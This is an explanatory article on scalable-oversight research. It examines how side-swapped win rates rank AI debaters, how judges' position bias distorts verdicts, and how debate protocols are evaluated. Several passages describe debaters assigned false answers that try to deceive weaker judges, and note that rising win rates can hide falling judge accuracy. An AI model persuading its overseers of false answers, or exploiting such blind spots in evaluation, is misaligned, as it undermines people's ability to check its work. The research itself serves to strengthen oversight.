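# Win rate with swapped sides as a measure of AI debaters and debate protocols

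## How AI debate works and what a "side" is

In AI debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge picks one of the answers. The judge can be a person or another model, and usually knows less than the debaters. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, the attempt to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided. They compare debaters by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a debater's answer. Because a raw count is unfair when one answer is easier to defend, each debater argues both sides, first for one answer and then for the other, and researchers average its two win rates to get the side-swapped win rate. They use this mainly to rank debaters, but have also proposed it as a guide to better protocols, the rules that set who argues, in what order, for how many rounds, and what the judge sees.

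### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using debate to make AI safer comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). People can train a model by demonstrating a task for it to imitate. If the task is too hard to demonstrate, such as a backflip, they can still rate the model's attempts. But some answers contain flaws too subtle for the rater to find. A second model could point out a flaw, but the rater may be unable to tell whether it is real, and the objection may itself need a rebuttal. Debate lets the two models keep responding to each other until the remaining dispute is simple enough for the judge to settle.

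In the basic game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, and might follow a simple instruction such as picking whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each debater to win more often. Once trained, the model can answer questions directly, without a debate.

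Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debaters have followed one line through a very large tree of possible arguments, each choosing the reply most damaging to the other. The hope is that the judge can learn about the whole tree from a single line chosen by two strong opponents. Similarly, a novice watching professionals play Go can tell from the final score who won, even if the novice could not have evaluated any single move.

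AI debate rests on the premise that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie. A counting problem shows why this might be true. Suppose Alice misstates how many prime numbers there are below some very large number. Her count for either the lower or the upper half of the range must also be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, Bob again identifies a wrong count, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge can check without counting all the primes. Bob only has to find a wrong count at each step, which is easier than keeping false counts consistent throughout the debate, as Alice must.

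Irving and colleagues stress that whether ordinary arguments behave like this is an empirical question. The judge may keep prior beliefs whatever Bob says. The debaters have to be roughly equal in strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob cannot refute. The honest debater also has to be able to carry out the computation its role requires. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the original theory let the honest debater simulate a deterministic AI system for an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. It presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, which grows far more slowly with the size of the problem, even against a dishonest opponent who may use exponentially many.

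If the premise holds, both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, and a win is evidence that the winner's answer is true. If it doesn't hold, a win is evidence only of persuasiveness, meaning a debater's tendency to win a given judge's approval whether or not its answer is correct.

### One debate from start to finish

It is hard to test debate on models that outthink their judges while such models are scarce, so Irving and his co-authors suggested giving the debaters information that the judge lacks. The debater then "knows more" than the judge, whereas the eventual system would "think better". *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach, and its set-up is a good one to follow step by step.

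The questions come from QuALITY, a dataset of multiple-choice reading questions about long texts. Khan and his co-authors used its science-fiction stories, which are typically about 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They kept a question only if every annotator with unlimited time answered it correctly and called it unambiguous, and more than half of the annotators with only 45 seconds to read answered it incorrectly. These questions have a clear answer but are hard to guess. They kept two of the four options, the correct answer and the "best distractor", which is the wrong answer that annotators found most tempting.

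Both debaters read the story, but the judge sees only the question and the two answers. The debaters receive nearly identical prompts, each with one answer to defend and the instruction to persuade the judge. Each debater can plan in a scratchpad that neither the judge nor the opponent reads.

The debate runs for three rounds, and each debater can write up to 150 words per round. In the first round, each debater tells the judge enough of the plot to follow the debate and makes its case. In the second, it attacks the biggest flaws in its opponent's argument, and in the third, it answers the attacks on its own argument. One debater had to show that J.F. Corrigan, one of the story's narrators, does not admire Ildwar Gorb, a man he meets who claims to come from an Earth-like planet. The debater pointed to Corrigan's immediate suspicion of a scam and quoted his curt dismissal, "Good-by, Mr. Gorb."

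The judge sees the story only through the debaters' quotes. A program strips the punctuation from each quote, puts it in lower case and marks it as verified if it finds an exact match in the text. The judge is told to trust only verified quotes. Without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a plot that made it right, and the judge would have no way of finding out. The check doesn't catch real quotes taken out of context.

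After the third round, the judge reads the transcript and chooses answer A or answer B. The debater who defended that answer wins.

In the 2018 design, debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so neither has to lie. Khan and colleagues instead assign the answers, so one debater in every pair defends a false one. Irving and colleagues had recommended assigning answers in experiments with human debaters, because two people free to choose might both prefer to tell the truth, and the experiment would then never test how well a lie holds up. Assigning answers also makes it possible to swap sides, since a debater that always picks the answer it believes never argues for the other one.

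Developers train most chat models to be honest, so a model told to defend a falsehood will sometimes concede. Khan et al. recommend QuALITY partly for this reason. A long story usually contains enough quotable lines to make a good distractor look right, whereas a wrong answer to a science or mathematics question can be very hard to make convincing.

### Turns, opponents and consultancy

In the reading debates, the rounds are simultaneous, so each debater sees only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. Rounds can also be sequential. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tried both forms in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. In their sequential version, Alice speaks first in each round and Bob reads her argument before writing his own, so he can rebut her closing argument but she cannot rebut his. Irving and colleagues had foreseen this asymmetry and suggested simultaneous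 turns as one remedy. Another was to hold two debates on the same question, with each debater speaking first in one of them, and have the judge decide who did better overall. This swaps the speaking order but not the answers, and the judge has to read twice as much.

Debates also vary in who the opponents are. In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself. Irving and colleagues wanted this for training because it guarantees opponents of equal strength. But self-play cannot show which of two debaters is better, because if both copies argue both answers, the model's average win rate must be one half, apart from chance. For that comparison, researchers use cross-play, in which different debaters meet. A debater is a model together with its prompt and its way of choosing what to say, so a model that submits its first draft and the same model submitting the most persuasive of sixteen drafts are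 two different debaters. The 2018 argument relies on opponents being equally strong, so it does not guarantee that the right answer wins in cross-play when a weak debater defends it against a strong one.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, a protocol in which a single model, the consultant, argues for an assigned answer without an opponent while the judge questions it. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge chooses between the two answers. Khan and colleagues ran every consultancy twice, once with the correct answer and once with the incorrect one, so that the judge could not assume the consultant was probably right. They also allowed the consultant 300 words a round, twice a debater's limit, to keep consultancy and debate transcripts equally long. Kenton and colleagues regard consultancy as a worst case of today's training by human feedback, one in which the person giving the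 feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong.

In consultancy, unlike in debate, nobody has an interest in exposing what the consultant leaves out. If the consultant avoids the one passage that would defeat its case, the judge, who hasn't read the story, has to think of asking for it. The judge's ability to ask questions doesn't separate the two, because a debate can allow it too (Khan and his co-authors call this interactive debate).

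### Why evaluators count wins

Judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer, can be computed only when someone knows the correct answers, as is the case for QuALITY. But debate is meant for questions where nobody will know them, because the models have surpassed the people who would write the answer key. Recording a win requires only the judge's verdict, so whoever runs the debates can do it for any question. This is why Khan and colleagues define their measure of debater skill through wins.

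Counting wins over both answers also guards against misleadingly high judge accuracy. If a debater conceded whenever it had to defend the wrong answer, judges would be right every time, but the debater would be useless on a question whose answer it did not know. Its win count would reveal the problem, because it would lose half its debates by conceding.

The drawback is that a win measures the judge's preference, and judges prefer one debater for bad reasons as well as good ones. Some of the bad reasons have nothing to do with what either debater wrote.

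### Three meanings of "side"

In an AI debate, "switching sides" can mean changing which answer a debater defends, where its arguments appear in the text the judge reads, or who speaks first. Each of these factors can let a debater win without arguing better than its opponent.

**Answer assignment** is which of the two answers a debater must defend. For example, the question might be whether Corrigan admires Gorb, in a story full of lines in which he brushes Gorb off. A clumsy debater assigned "no" can beat a skilful one assigned "yes" by quoting a few of those lines. The easier answer to defend may also be wrong, because a correct answer that has to be inferred from the story may have no quotable sentence to support it, while the wrong answer has several.

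**Label position** is whether an answer and its arguments reach the judge as A, printed first, or as B. Suppose two debaters argue equally well and the judge, when in doubt, tends to say A. The debater labeled A wins, but if the labels are swapped and the same arguments are reprinted word for word, the other debater wins. Simultaneous rounds do not remove this bias, because one debater's arguments must still be printed first. Khan and his co-authors avoided the problem for the debaters by giving each one a copy of the transcript with its own arguments first, but this cannot be done for the judge, who has no side.

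**Speaking order** is who goes first in a round where the second speaker can read and answer the first speaker's argument. In the final round, the second speaker could falsely claim that the opponent's best quote comes from a dream scene. One sentence would expose the claim, but the opponent has no turn left. The holiday debate has the same weakness if it stops at an arbitrary point. Alaska looks right after the passport objection, but Bali looks right after one more reply.

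An experimenter can swap the debaters' labels by changing them in an existing transcript and asking the judge to decide again. If the experimenter swaps their answers or speaking order, the debaters must write new arguments. Speaking order matters here because a reply depends on what its author had read.

It is also easy to swap one part of a side, such as the answer, and overlook another, such as the label. If a testing script always labels the first listed answer A, debaters who trade answers also trade labels, and a judge's bias toward A helps each of them once. If the script instead always labels the first debater A, whichever answer it holds, that debater stays A and at the top of the page in both debates, so the judge's bias raises its average.

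## The 2024 reading-comprehension debates: defining win rate and swapping answers

After debaters swap answers, an evaluator still has to choose which verdicts to count and how to combine them into one number. Khan and colleagues made both choices for their reading-comprehension debates.

### From verdicts to a win rate

The definition starts with a dataset of N questions. Each question qᵢ has two candidate answers, aᵢ₁ and aᵢ₂. The numbers 1 and 2 are only labels, and either answer can be the correct one.

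A match is a triple (D₁, D₂, J) of two debaters and a judge. The debater listed first defends answer aᵢ₁ on every question, and the other defends aᵢ₂. If the debaters trade answers, the match becomes (D₂, D₁, J).

J(qᵢ, aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂) stands for the answer that the judge picks on question i. The symbol 1{…} is an indicator, which equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false. The win rate of D₁ is the mean of the indicators:

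ω₁(D₁, D₂, J) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1{J(qᵢ, aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂) = aᵢ₁}

ω₁ is the fraction of questions on which the judge picks D₁'s answer. The judge's pick depends on the transcript, although the transcript doesn't appear in the formula. If the debaters sample their arguments with any randomness, a second run of the same match can therefore give a different ω₁.

To cancel the advantage of an easier answer, Khan and colleagues also run the flipped match (D₂, D₁, J), in which D₁ wins whenever the judge picks aᵢ₂, and average D₁'s two win rates. They describe this step in words. Written out, it is:

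ω̄₁(D₁, D₂, J) = ½ × [ω₁(D₁, D₂, J) + 1 − ω₁(D₂, D₁, J)]

The last term is the share of questions on which aᵢ₁ wins when D₂ defends it, so D₁, defending aᵢ₂, wins one minus that share. They call D₁ more persuasive than D₂ if ω̄₁ is greater than ½.

On each question, either one debater wins both of the swapped debates (a sweep) or each debater wins one (a split). A split gives each debater half a point, so D₁'s side-swapped win rate is ½ plus half the difference between the share of questions that D₁ sweeps and the share that D₂ sweeps. A win rate of 0.50 can therefore come from two debaters who split every question or from two who each sweep half of them.

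The win rate depends on the judge, J, as well as on the debaters. In one match, GPT-3.5-Turbo, submitting the most persuasive of sixteen drafts, debated Claude 2.1, which wrote only one. GPT-3.5-Turbo's win rate was 0.423 when GPT-4-Turbo judged the transcripts and 0.527 when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. Under the rule, the winner changes with the judge, so "more persuasive" has to mean more persuasive to a particular judge.

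The rule also does not account for chance. Khan and colleagues list win rates for 40 pairings of debaters, each over 291 questions. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, five of the 40 win rates are within 0.01 of one half. If every debate were a coin toss, the standard error over 291 swapped pairs would be about 0.02, and it could reach 0.03 if whichever debater won the first debate on a question always won the second too. A win rate of 0.504 satisfies the rule but does not show that one debater is better.

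### An illustration with 100 questions

Suppose D₁ and D₂ debate each of 100 questions twice, swapping answers the second time. D₁ wins 85 of the 100 debates in which it argues for the correct answer and 35 of the 100 in which it argues for the incorrect one. Its side-swapped win rate is (0.85 + 0.35)/2 = 0.60, so it is more persuasive than D₂.

An evaluator who ran only the first hundred debates would report a win rate of 0.85 for D₁ and conclude that D₁ is far stronger. If the evaluator instead ran only the second hundred, with the same debaters, questions and judge, they would report 0.35 and conclude that D₂ is stronger.

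The evaluator could instead hold one debate per question and toss a coin to decide who defends which answer. This also gives 0.60 on average, but D₁ may by chance get the easier answer more than half the time. Over 200 single debates at these win rates, the standard error is about 0.035. Over 100 swapped pairs, which also take 200 debates, it is about 0.030 if the outcomes of separate debates are independent. Swapping guarantees that D₁ defends the correct answer exactly half the time, even if the evaluator doesn't know which answers are correct.

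### A difference between two accuracies

When an answer key does exist, the side-swapped win rate has a simple relation to judge accuracy. Let A₁ be the judge's accuracy in the debates where D₁ has the correct answer, and A₂ its accuracy where D₂ has it. In the first set of debates, D₁ wins whenever the judge is right, so its win rate is A₁. In the second set, D₁ has the incorrect answer and wins only when the judge is wrong, so its win rate is 1 − A₂. The average is

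ω̄₁ = ½ × (A₁ + 1 − A₂) = ½ + (A₁ − A₂)/2

In the illustration, A₁ is 0.85. D₁ wins 35 debates with the incorrect answer, so the judge is right in the other 65 and A₂ is 0.65. The formula gives ½ + 0.20/2 = 0.60, as before.

The side-swapped win rate is thus a measure of how much more accurate the judge is when D₁, and not D₂, defends the truth. It contains no information about how accurate the judge is overall. All three of the following invented cases give D₁ the same win rate:

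| Judge accuracy when D₁ has the correct answer (A₁) | Judge accuracy when D₂ has the correct answer (A₂) | Mean judge accuracy | Side-swapped win rate of D₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

In the bottom row, the judge picks the wrong answer three times out of four. D₁ is still the more persuasive debater, because it wins more often than D₂ does when defending the same answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

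Self-play is the extreme case, because A₁ equals A₂ and the win rate stays at one half however accurate the judge is. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. In one comparison, GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 85% before the debates to 90% after, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068). A side-swapped win rate would have been one half for both judges, so it could not have shown which judge the debates had helped.

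The identity does set limits on accuracy when a win rate is far from one half. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, the most one-sided pairing that Khan and colleagues list is Claude 2.1 against GPT-3.5-Turbo. Claude revised its arguments using the most helpful of sixteen critiques, while GPT-3.5-Turbo submitted its only draft. Claude's win rate was 0.865, so by the identity A₁ − A₂ must be 0.73. Since A₁ can't exceed 1, A₂ can't exceed 0.27. We can therefore tell from the win rate alone that when GPT-3.5-Turbo had the correct answer, the judge picked it at most 27% of the time. The 2018 proposal warned about this danger of unequal opponents.

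### How lopsided questions pull the average towards one half

Swapping removes the advantage of having the easier answer, but the size of that advantage still affects the result. A simple model shows how. Suppose each debate depends on two numbers: a skill gap s, which is positive if D₁ is the better debater, and an answer advantage b, which helps whoever has the easier answer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = ½. Then D₁ wins with probability

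- σ(s + b) when it has the easier answer
- σ(s − b) when it has the harder answer

and its side-swapped win rate is the mean of the two.

This mean exceeds ½ exactly when s is positive. The mean exceeds ½ when σ(s + b) > 1 − σ(s − b), and the right side equals σ(b − s) because the logistic curve is symmetric. Because the curve always rises, this means s + b > b − s, which simplifies to s > 0. In this model, the better debater's win rate averaged over both sides is therefore always above ½, however much the question favors one answer.

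The margin, however, shrinks as b grows. With a skill gap of s = 1, D₁ gets these win rates:

| Answer advantage b | With the easier answer | With the harder answer | Side-swapped win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

At b = 3, each debater usually wins one of the two debates on a question, because the easier answer nearly always wins. The skill gap is as large as on a question with evenly matched answers, but it rarely shows in the results.

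Evaluators therefore cannot compare the sizes of win rates measured on different datasets. A debater that scores 0.55 on lopsided questions may have a larger lead in skill than one that scores 0.60 on even questions. In this model, 0.60 on even questions corresponds to a skill gap of only about 0.4. An evaluator also needs between six and seven times as many debates on lopsided questions (b = 3) as on even ones (b = 0) to establish D₁'s lead with the same confidence.

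When GPT-4-Turbo debated itself on the QuALITY questions, submitting the best of sixteen drafts, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was right 76% of the time. If every question favoured the correct answer equally, b would be about 1.15, and a skill gap of 1 would give a win rate of 0.68 instead of 0.73, which is a mild distortion. But the judge would also be right 76% of the time if 76% of the questions overwhelmingly favoured the correct answer and the rest overwhelmingly favoured the wrong one. Whoever argued the favoured answer would then win, so every side-swapped win rate would be one half. Judge accuracy alone can't rule this out, but Claude 2.1's win rate of 0.865 shows that the questions were nowhere near so lopsided for that pairing.

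One side may have a larger advantage in debates on moral questions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, used the same win rate on 145 moral dilemmas and contested questions with no agreed answer. In their simultaneous debates, the judge gave 24 verdicts on each question, across different pairs of debaters, and on average 84.5% of those verdicts went to the same position. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part.

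Agreement that high limits how large a win rate can be. Suppose that, for one pair of debaters, 84.5% of verdicts go to the favoured position, counting both assignments together. At best, D₁ wins every debate in which it has the favoured position. D₂ must then win 69% of the debates in which D₂ has it, since 100% and 69% average 84.5%. That leaves D₁ with 31% from the harder side and a side-swapped win rate of about 0.655, which it could exceed only if the favoured position won less often.

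Evaluators can reduce this pull by combining the two debates differently. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also had debaters argue each question twice and trade sides. They averaged the judge's confidence in a debater over both debates, and the debater won the question if the average was above 50%, instead of getting a win for each debate. Suppose the judge's confidence in D₁ matches the probabilities in the model at s = 1 and b = 3. It is 98% when D₁ has the easier answer and 12% when it has the harder one. The average is 55%, so D₁ wins the question. If every question is like this, D₁ has a win rate of 1, whereas the measure used by Khan and colleagues gives it 0.55.

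When each debater wins one of the two swapped debates, the method of Arnesen and colleagues uses information that counting wins ignores, but it relies on the judge's stated confidence. Khan and colleagues found that the language models they used as judges were consistently overconfident. If a judge reports 99% for nearly every answer it picks, a difference of a fraction of a percentage point between the two debates decides who wins the question. Win rates calculated in these two ways are not interchangeable, even though both come from swapped debates.

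### The assumption about performance across questions

Khan and colleagues call D₁ more persuasive when its average exceeds one half, "Assuming debaters perform equally well across all questions". They don't explain this condition further. It can't mean that a debater wins equally often on every question, since they introduced swapping because some answers are easier to defend than others.

The natural reading of the logistic model is that the skill gap s stays the same across questions while the answer advantage b varies. The rule then works on any set of questions. It also works if s varies, as long as D₁ is always the better debater, because D₁'s expected side-swapped win rate is then above one half on every question and therefore on any mixture of them.

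The trouble starts when each debater is better at a different kind of question. Some questions about a story turn on a line that a debater can quote, and others require the reader to infer something the story never states. Suppose D₁ is good at finding quotes and D₂ at explaining inferences. D₁'s side-swapped win rate is 0.70 on the quote questions and 0.35 on the inference questions. (These numbers are also invented.) If the dataset has equal numbers of each, D₁ scores

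0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.525

and comes out ahead. If 30% are quote questions and 70% are inference questions, it scores

0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 0.455

and comes out behind. The ranking changes when quote questions make up about 43% of the dataset. Neither debater has changed, and both have argued both sides of every question. Swapping balances the answers within each question, but it does nothing about which questions are in the dataset.

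Some evidence suggests that questions make different demands on debaters. Khan and colleagues read every debate in which a human judge had picked the wrong answer and recorded what had contributed to the mistake. Poor use of evidence by the debater with the correct answer contributed to the mistake in 67% of these debates. In 26%, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. Choosing quotes well would prevent many of the mistakes in the first group but would help less when no good quote exists. The analysis doesn't show that any two debaters rank differently on different kinds of question. That would require separate win rates for each kind.

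Another finding supports the assumption. Khan and colleagues ranked their debaters on 291 questions and measured judge accuracy in self-play on a different set of 400. Debaters that ranked higher on the first set led to more accurate judgments on the second, so what the ranking measured carried over to new questions. But both sets came from the same collection of science-fiction stories and passed through the same filter, so the result is only weak evidence that the ranking would carry over to a different subject, such as physics.

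The moral-dilemma debates bear on the assumption more directly. Carro and colleagues found that all four of their models were more persuasive when defending positions they had favoured beforehand. A model's skill therefore depends on the question and the side it defends. Swapping has every model argue both sides, but two models with different beliefs can still be strong on different questions.

Later work has sometimes dropped this assumption. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) copied the win-rate formula, the swap and the threshold of one half without it. They write that the averaged score "ensures fairness", but it ensures fairness only between the two answers to a question, not between debaters who are strong on different questions.

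The omission matters more when there are few questions, and some of their experiments used only three, five or ten. In the invented example above, D₁'s expected win rate is 0.58 on two quote questions and one inference question, but 0.47 on one quote question and two inference questions. Replacing a single question therefore changes the expected winner, even without any random variation in the debates themselves.

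In the same study, Reedi and colleagues also scored pairs of debating strategies on how often they led the judge to the correct answer. That score gave every question its own difficulty rating, so a pair lost less credit for failing on a hard question. Their score for winning debates had no difficulty rating. Adding one would not have solved the problem of mixed strengths, because it makes a question harder or easier for every debater. A model can represent a debater that wins on quotes and loses on inferences only if it includes a separate skill for each kind of question.

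Without the assumption, a side-swapped win rate above one half supports only the conclusion that D₁ persuaded this judge more often than D₂ did on this mix of questions. An evaluator who wants to say more can report the win rate for each kind of question. If D₁ is ahead on every kind, it would also be ahead on any other mix of them.

### Separate ratings for correct and incorrect answers

The average also doesn't distinguish a debater that is excellent at defending true answers and poor at defending false ones from one with the opposite strengths. Both could have a win rate of 0.60. Khan and colleagues separate the two abilities with Elo ratings, which are numbers fitted so that the differences between debaters' ratings predict their win rates. Each debater gets an aggregate rating from its side-swapped win rates. They also use the answer key to rate it separately for defending correct answers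 and incorrect ones, as if each role were a different player.

In a match where D₁ has all the correct answers, its "correct" player meets the "incorrect" player of D₂. The predicted win rate of D₁ is

ω_C(D₁, D₂, J) = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where d is the incorrect rating of D₂ minus the correct rating of D₁. If the two ratings are equal, d is zero and the prediction is one half. A lead of 400 points for D₁ means odds of ten to one in its favour.

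In the illustration with 100 questions, D₁ won 85% of the debates in which it defended the correct answer, so its correct rating must be about 301 points above D₂'s incorrect rating. D₂ won 65% of the debates in which it defended the correct answer, so its correct rating is about 108 points above D₁'s incorrect rating. An evaluator can't tell from these two gaps whether D₁ is good at defending the truth or D₂ is bad at defending falsehoods. The evaluator also needs results from other debaters that have met them both, as in the tournament that supplied the published ratings.

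In the tournament, models were more persuasive when they were assigned the correct answer. The gap between the correct and incorrect ratings was also larger for debaters with higher aggregate ratings. Khan and colleagues conclude that telling the truth is easier than lying in debates on QuALITY, as the 2018 proposal assumed of debate in general. Calculating the separate correct and incorrect ratings requires an answer key, as does measuring judge accuracy.

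The side-swapped win rate gives equal weight to defending true answers and defending false ones. A debater's average rises by 0.05 if it wins ten more of every hundred debates in which it defends the true answer, and by the same amount if it wins ten more of every hundred in which it defends the false one. Although debate is meant to find the truth, an evaluator without an answer key can't give extra weight to wins for true answers, because it doesn't know which wins those were.

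It is also useful for debaters to argue well for false answers, because concessions inflate judge accuracy. When Khan and colleagues gave the debater with the incorrect answer its own prompt, with tips on how to deceive, judge accuracy went up, usually because the debater admitted that it was defending the incorrect answer. They went back to one prompt for both debaters and chose between prompts by Elo rating. They note that a stronger prompt can leave average accuracy unchanged if it helps the true and false sides equally.

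Conceding lowers a debater's win rate only if the opponent doesn't also concede. If both debaters always concede when they have the wrong answer, the judge is always right, A₁ and A₂ are both 1, and each debater scores one half. Two evenly matched debaters who never concede would also score one half each, so to tell the two cases apart, an evaluator has to read some transcripts or include an opponent known to argue both sides.

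Khan and colleagues advise other researchers to optimise for Elo rating based on both sides because, they say, the debater with the best rating will be the most persuasive for both correct and incorrect answers. The formula doesn't guarantee this. Suppose two debaters face the same opponent. One wins 85% of its debates with correct answers and 35% with incorrect ones, for an average of 60%. The other wins 62% and 56%, for an average of 59%. The first debater has the higher average but is much less persuasive for incorrect answers.

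The formula does not separate wins on the correct side from wins on the incorrect side, so the win rate can also rise because debaters get better at arguing for wrong answers. On QuALITY, debaters with higher ratings had a larger advantage on the correct side, so judge accuracy rose with win rate. On a new dataset, debaters might improve mainly on the incorrect side. The win rate would rise just as much while judge accuracy fell, and an evaluator without an answer key could not detect the fall.

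## Judging the same transcript twice: bias towards the first or second answer

A judge may favour an answer because of its position, such as the one labelled A and printed first. Having debaters trade answers does not prevent this position bias, so Khan and colleagues also had the judge read every finished transcript twice, once in its original form and once with A and B exchanged.

### How the transcript swap works

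In the original transcript, answer 1 is option A and answer 2 is option B. Debater A argues for answer 1 and comes first in each round. In the swapped transcript, answer 2 is option A, and its debater becomes Debater A and comes first. The arguments stay the same, word for word. If the judge picks answer 1 both times, the layout did not change the verdict. If the judge picks option A both times, each answer wins once.

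The swap changes an answer's letter and its place on the page together, so it balances a judge's bias towards either but can't separate the two biases. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had three models compare pairs of similar answers in both orders. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases. When the researchers renamed the two assistants in the prompt, that fell to 11%, and Claude-v1 favoured the second answer in 29%. Much of its apparent preference for the first answer had been a preference for the name "Assistant A".

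Judging a transcript again takes far less computation than running a new debate. A three-round debate contains six arguments, so if debaters submit the most persuasive of sixteen drafts each time, a new debate takes at least 96 drafts, while re-judging takes one more verdict. Re-judging is also a cleaner test of the judge, because the new arguments in a new debate could change the verdict. But it doesn't remove the advantage of defending an easier answer, since each debater still defends the same answer.

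### Four judgments per question

An evaluator who uses both swaps runs two debates on each question and has the judge read each debate in both orders. The right-hand columns of this table show who wins if the judge always picks A and who wins if it always picks answer 1.

| Judgment | D₁ defends | Option A | Winner if the judge always picks A | Winner if the judge always picks answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
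| Debate 1, original order | Answer 1 | Answer 1 | D₁ | D₁ |
| Debate 1, swapped order | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | D₂ | D₁ |
| Debate 2, original order | Answer 2 | Answer 1 | D₂ | D₂ |
| Debate 2, swapped order | Answer 2 | Answer 2 | D₁ | D₂ |

D₁'s win rate is its share of the four verdicts, averaged over all questions. Both of these judges give D₁ a win rate of one half, which is correct because their verdicts don't depend on anything D₁ wrote.

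Judging each debate only in its original order would already make the average fair, since debaters who swap answers also swap labels. But the evaluator needs the other two judgments to tell a biased judge from a lopsided question, because both judges in the table give the same verdicts in the original order, a win for D₁ and then a win for D₂.

The transcript swap matters more for judge accuracy. In self-play, a judge biased towards answer A will seem more accurate than it is if A is correct more often than B. Khan and colleagues give this as their reason for keeping a balanced set of swapped and unswapped transcripts.

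Carro and colleagues used the full design in their simultaneous debates on moral questions. Each of the six pairs of their four models debated every question twice, and the judge read each debate in both orders, giving 24 verdicts per question. Their sequential debates gave only 12, because putting a reply before the argument it answers would make the exchange incoherent.

### Keeping letters and names out of the arguments

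The swap works only if the arguments still make sense afterwards. Suppose the debater defending answer 1 writes, "Answer B ignores what Corrigan says at the end." Once the labels change, answer B is the debater's own answer, so the debater appears to criticize their own case. Khan and colleagues therefore wrote debater prompts that mention neither A and B nor the opponent's name, so the debaters had no labels to repeat. Replacing the labels afterwards would have been harder than it sounds. If the debaters were called Alice and Bob, for example, a program would also have to correct every "his" and "her".

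This precaution fails when the judge can ask questions during the debate. Human judges often address a debater by name or refer to an answer by its letter, so Khan and colleagues left these identifiers in the prompts for interactive debates. The judge's questions also shape the arguments that follow. A judge who leans towards A from the start might ask Debater B all the hard questions, and swapping the order in the transcript afterwards would not undo that. An interactive debate therefore has to be run twice, with the positions swapped the second time.

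Position bias can also enter before judging, when a scoring model chooses among a debater's drafts. It does less harm there because the model scores all sixteen drafts in the same position. If the bias raises every score equally, the same draft still scores highest.

### How strong the bias is

Khan and colleagues compared judges on the 47 questions from their main human trial. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest position bias under every protocol, while human judges and GPT-4-Turbo had similarly little. The human judges were more biased when they saw the question and the two answers without a transcript, as one would expect if position matters most when a judge has little other information.

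Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-4. Its verdicts were consistent in 65% of cases when it compared two similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5, and in 98.8% when it compared answers from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, a much weaker model. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, also reports that the bias is strongest when the two responses are close in quality. Position bias therefore distorts results most in matches between debaters of similar skill, who are already the hardest to rank.

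A judge's confidence doesn't reliably show which verdicts were affected by the order of the answers. Khan and colleagues first considered reading confidence from GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without chat training, because they expected its probabilities to be better calibrated. It always predicted A, so they used GPT-4-Turbo. They expected its confidence to be near 50% whenever swapping the answers reversed its verdict. Its average confidence was lower in those cases. But they also report that in 25% of cases it reversed its verdict and was still over 98% confident, so discarding low-confidence verdicts would not remove these reversals.

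Those judges date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer models have the bias too. For the LLM Position Bias Benchmark, @LechMazur (2026) had models compare two lightly edited versions of the same story in both orders. The median model switched its choice of story when the order was swapped in 45% of the pairs on which it gave decisive verdicts. GPT-5.4 did so in 66%, the highest rate of any model tested. A judge choosing at random would switch half the time, so indecision between near-identical texts could explain most of the 45%, but a rate of 66% must include a systematic preference for one position. Khan and colleagues had suggested that weaker models are more biased because they guess, but GPT-5.4 is far more capable than any judge they tested.

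*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar test on 1,120 pairs of answers. Swapping the order of the answers led to inconsistent verdicts in 25% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama3-8B.

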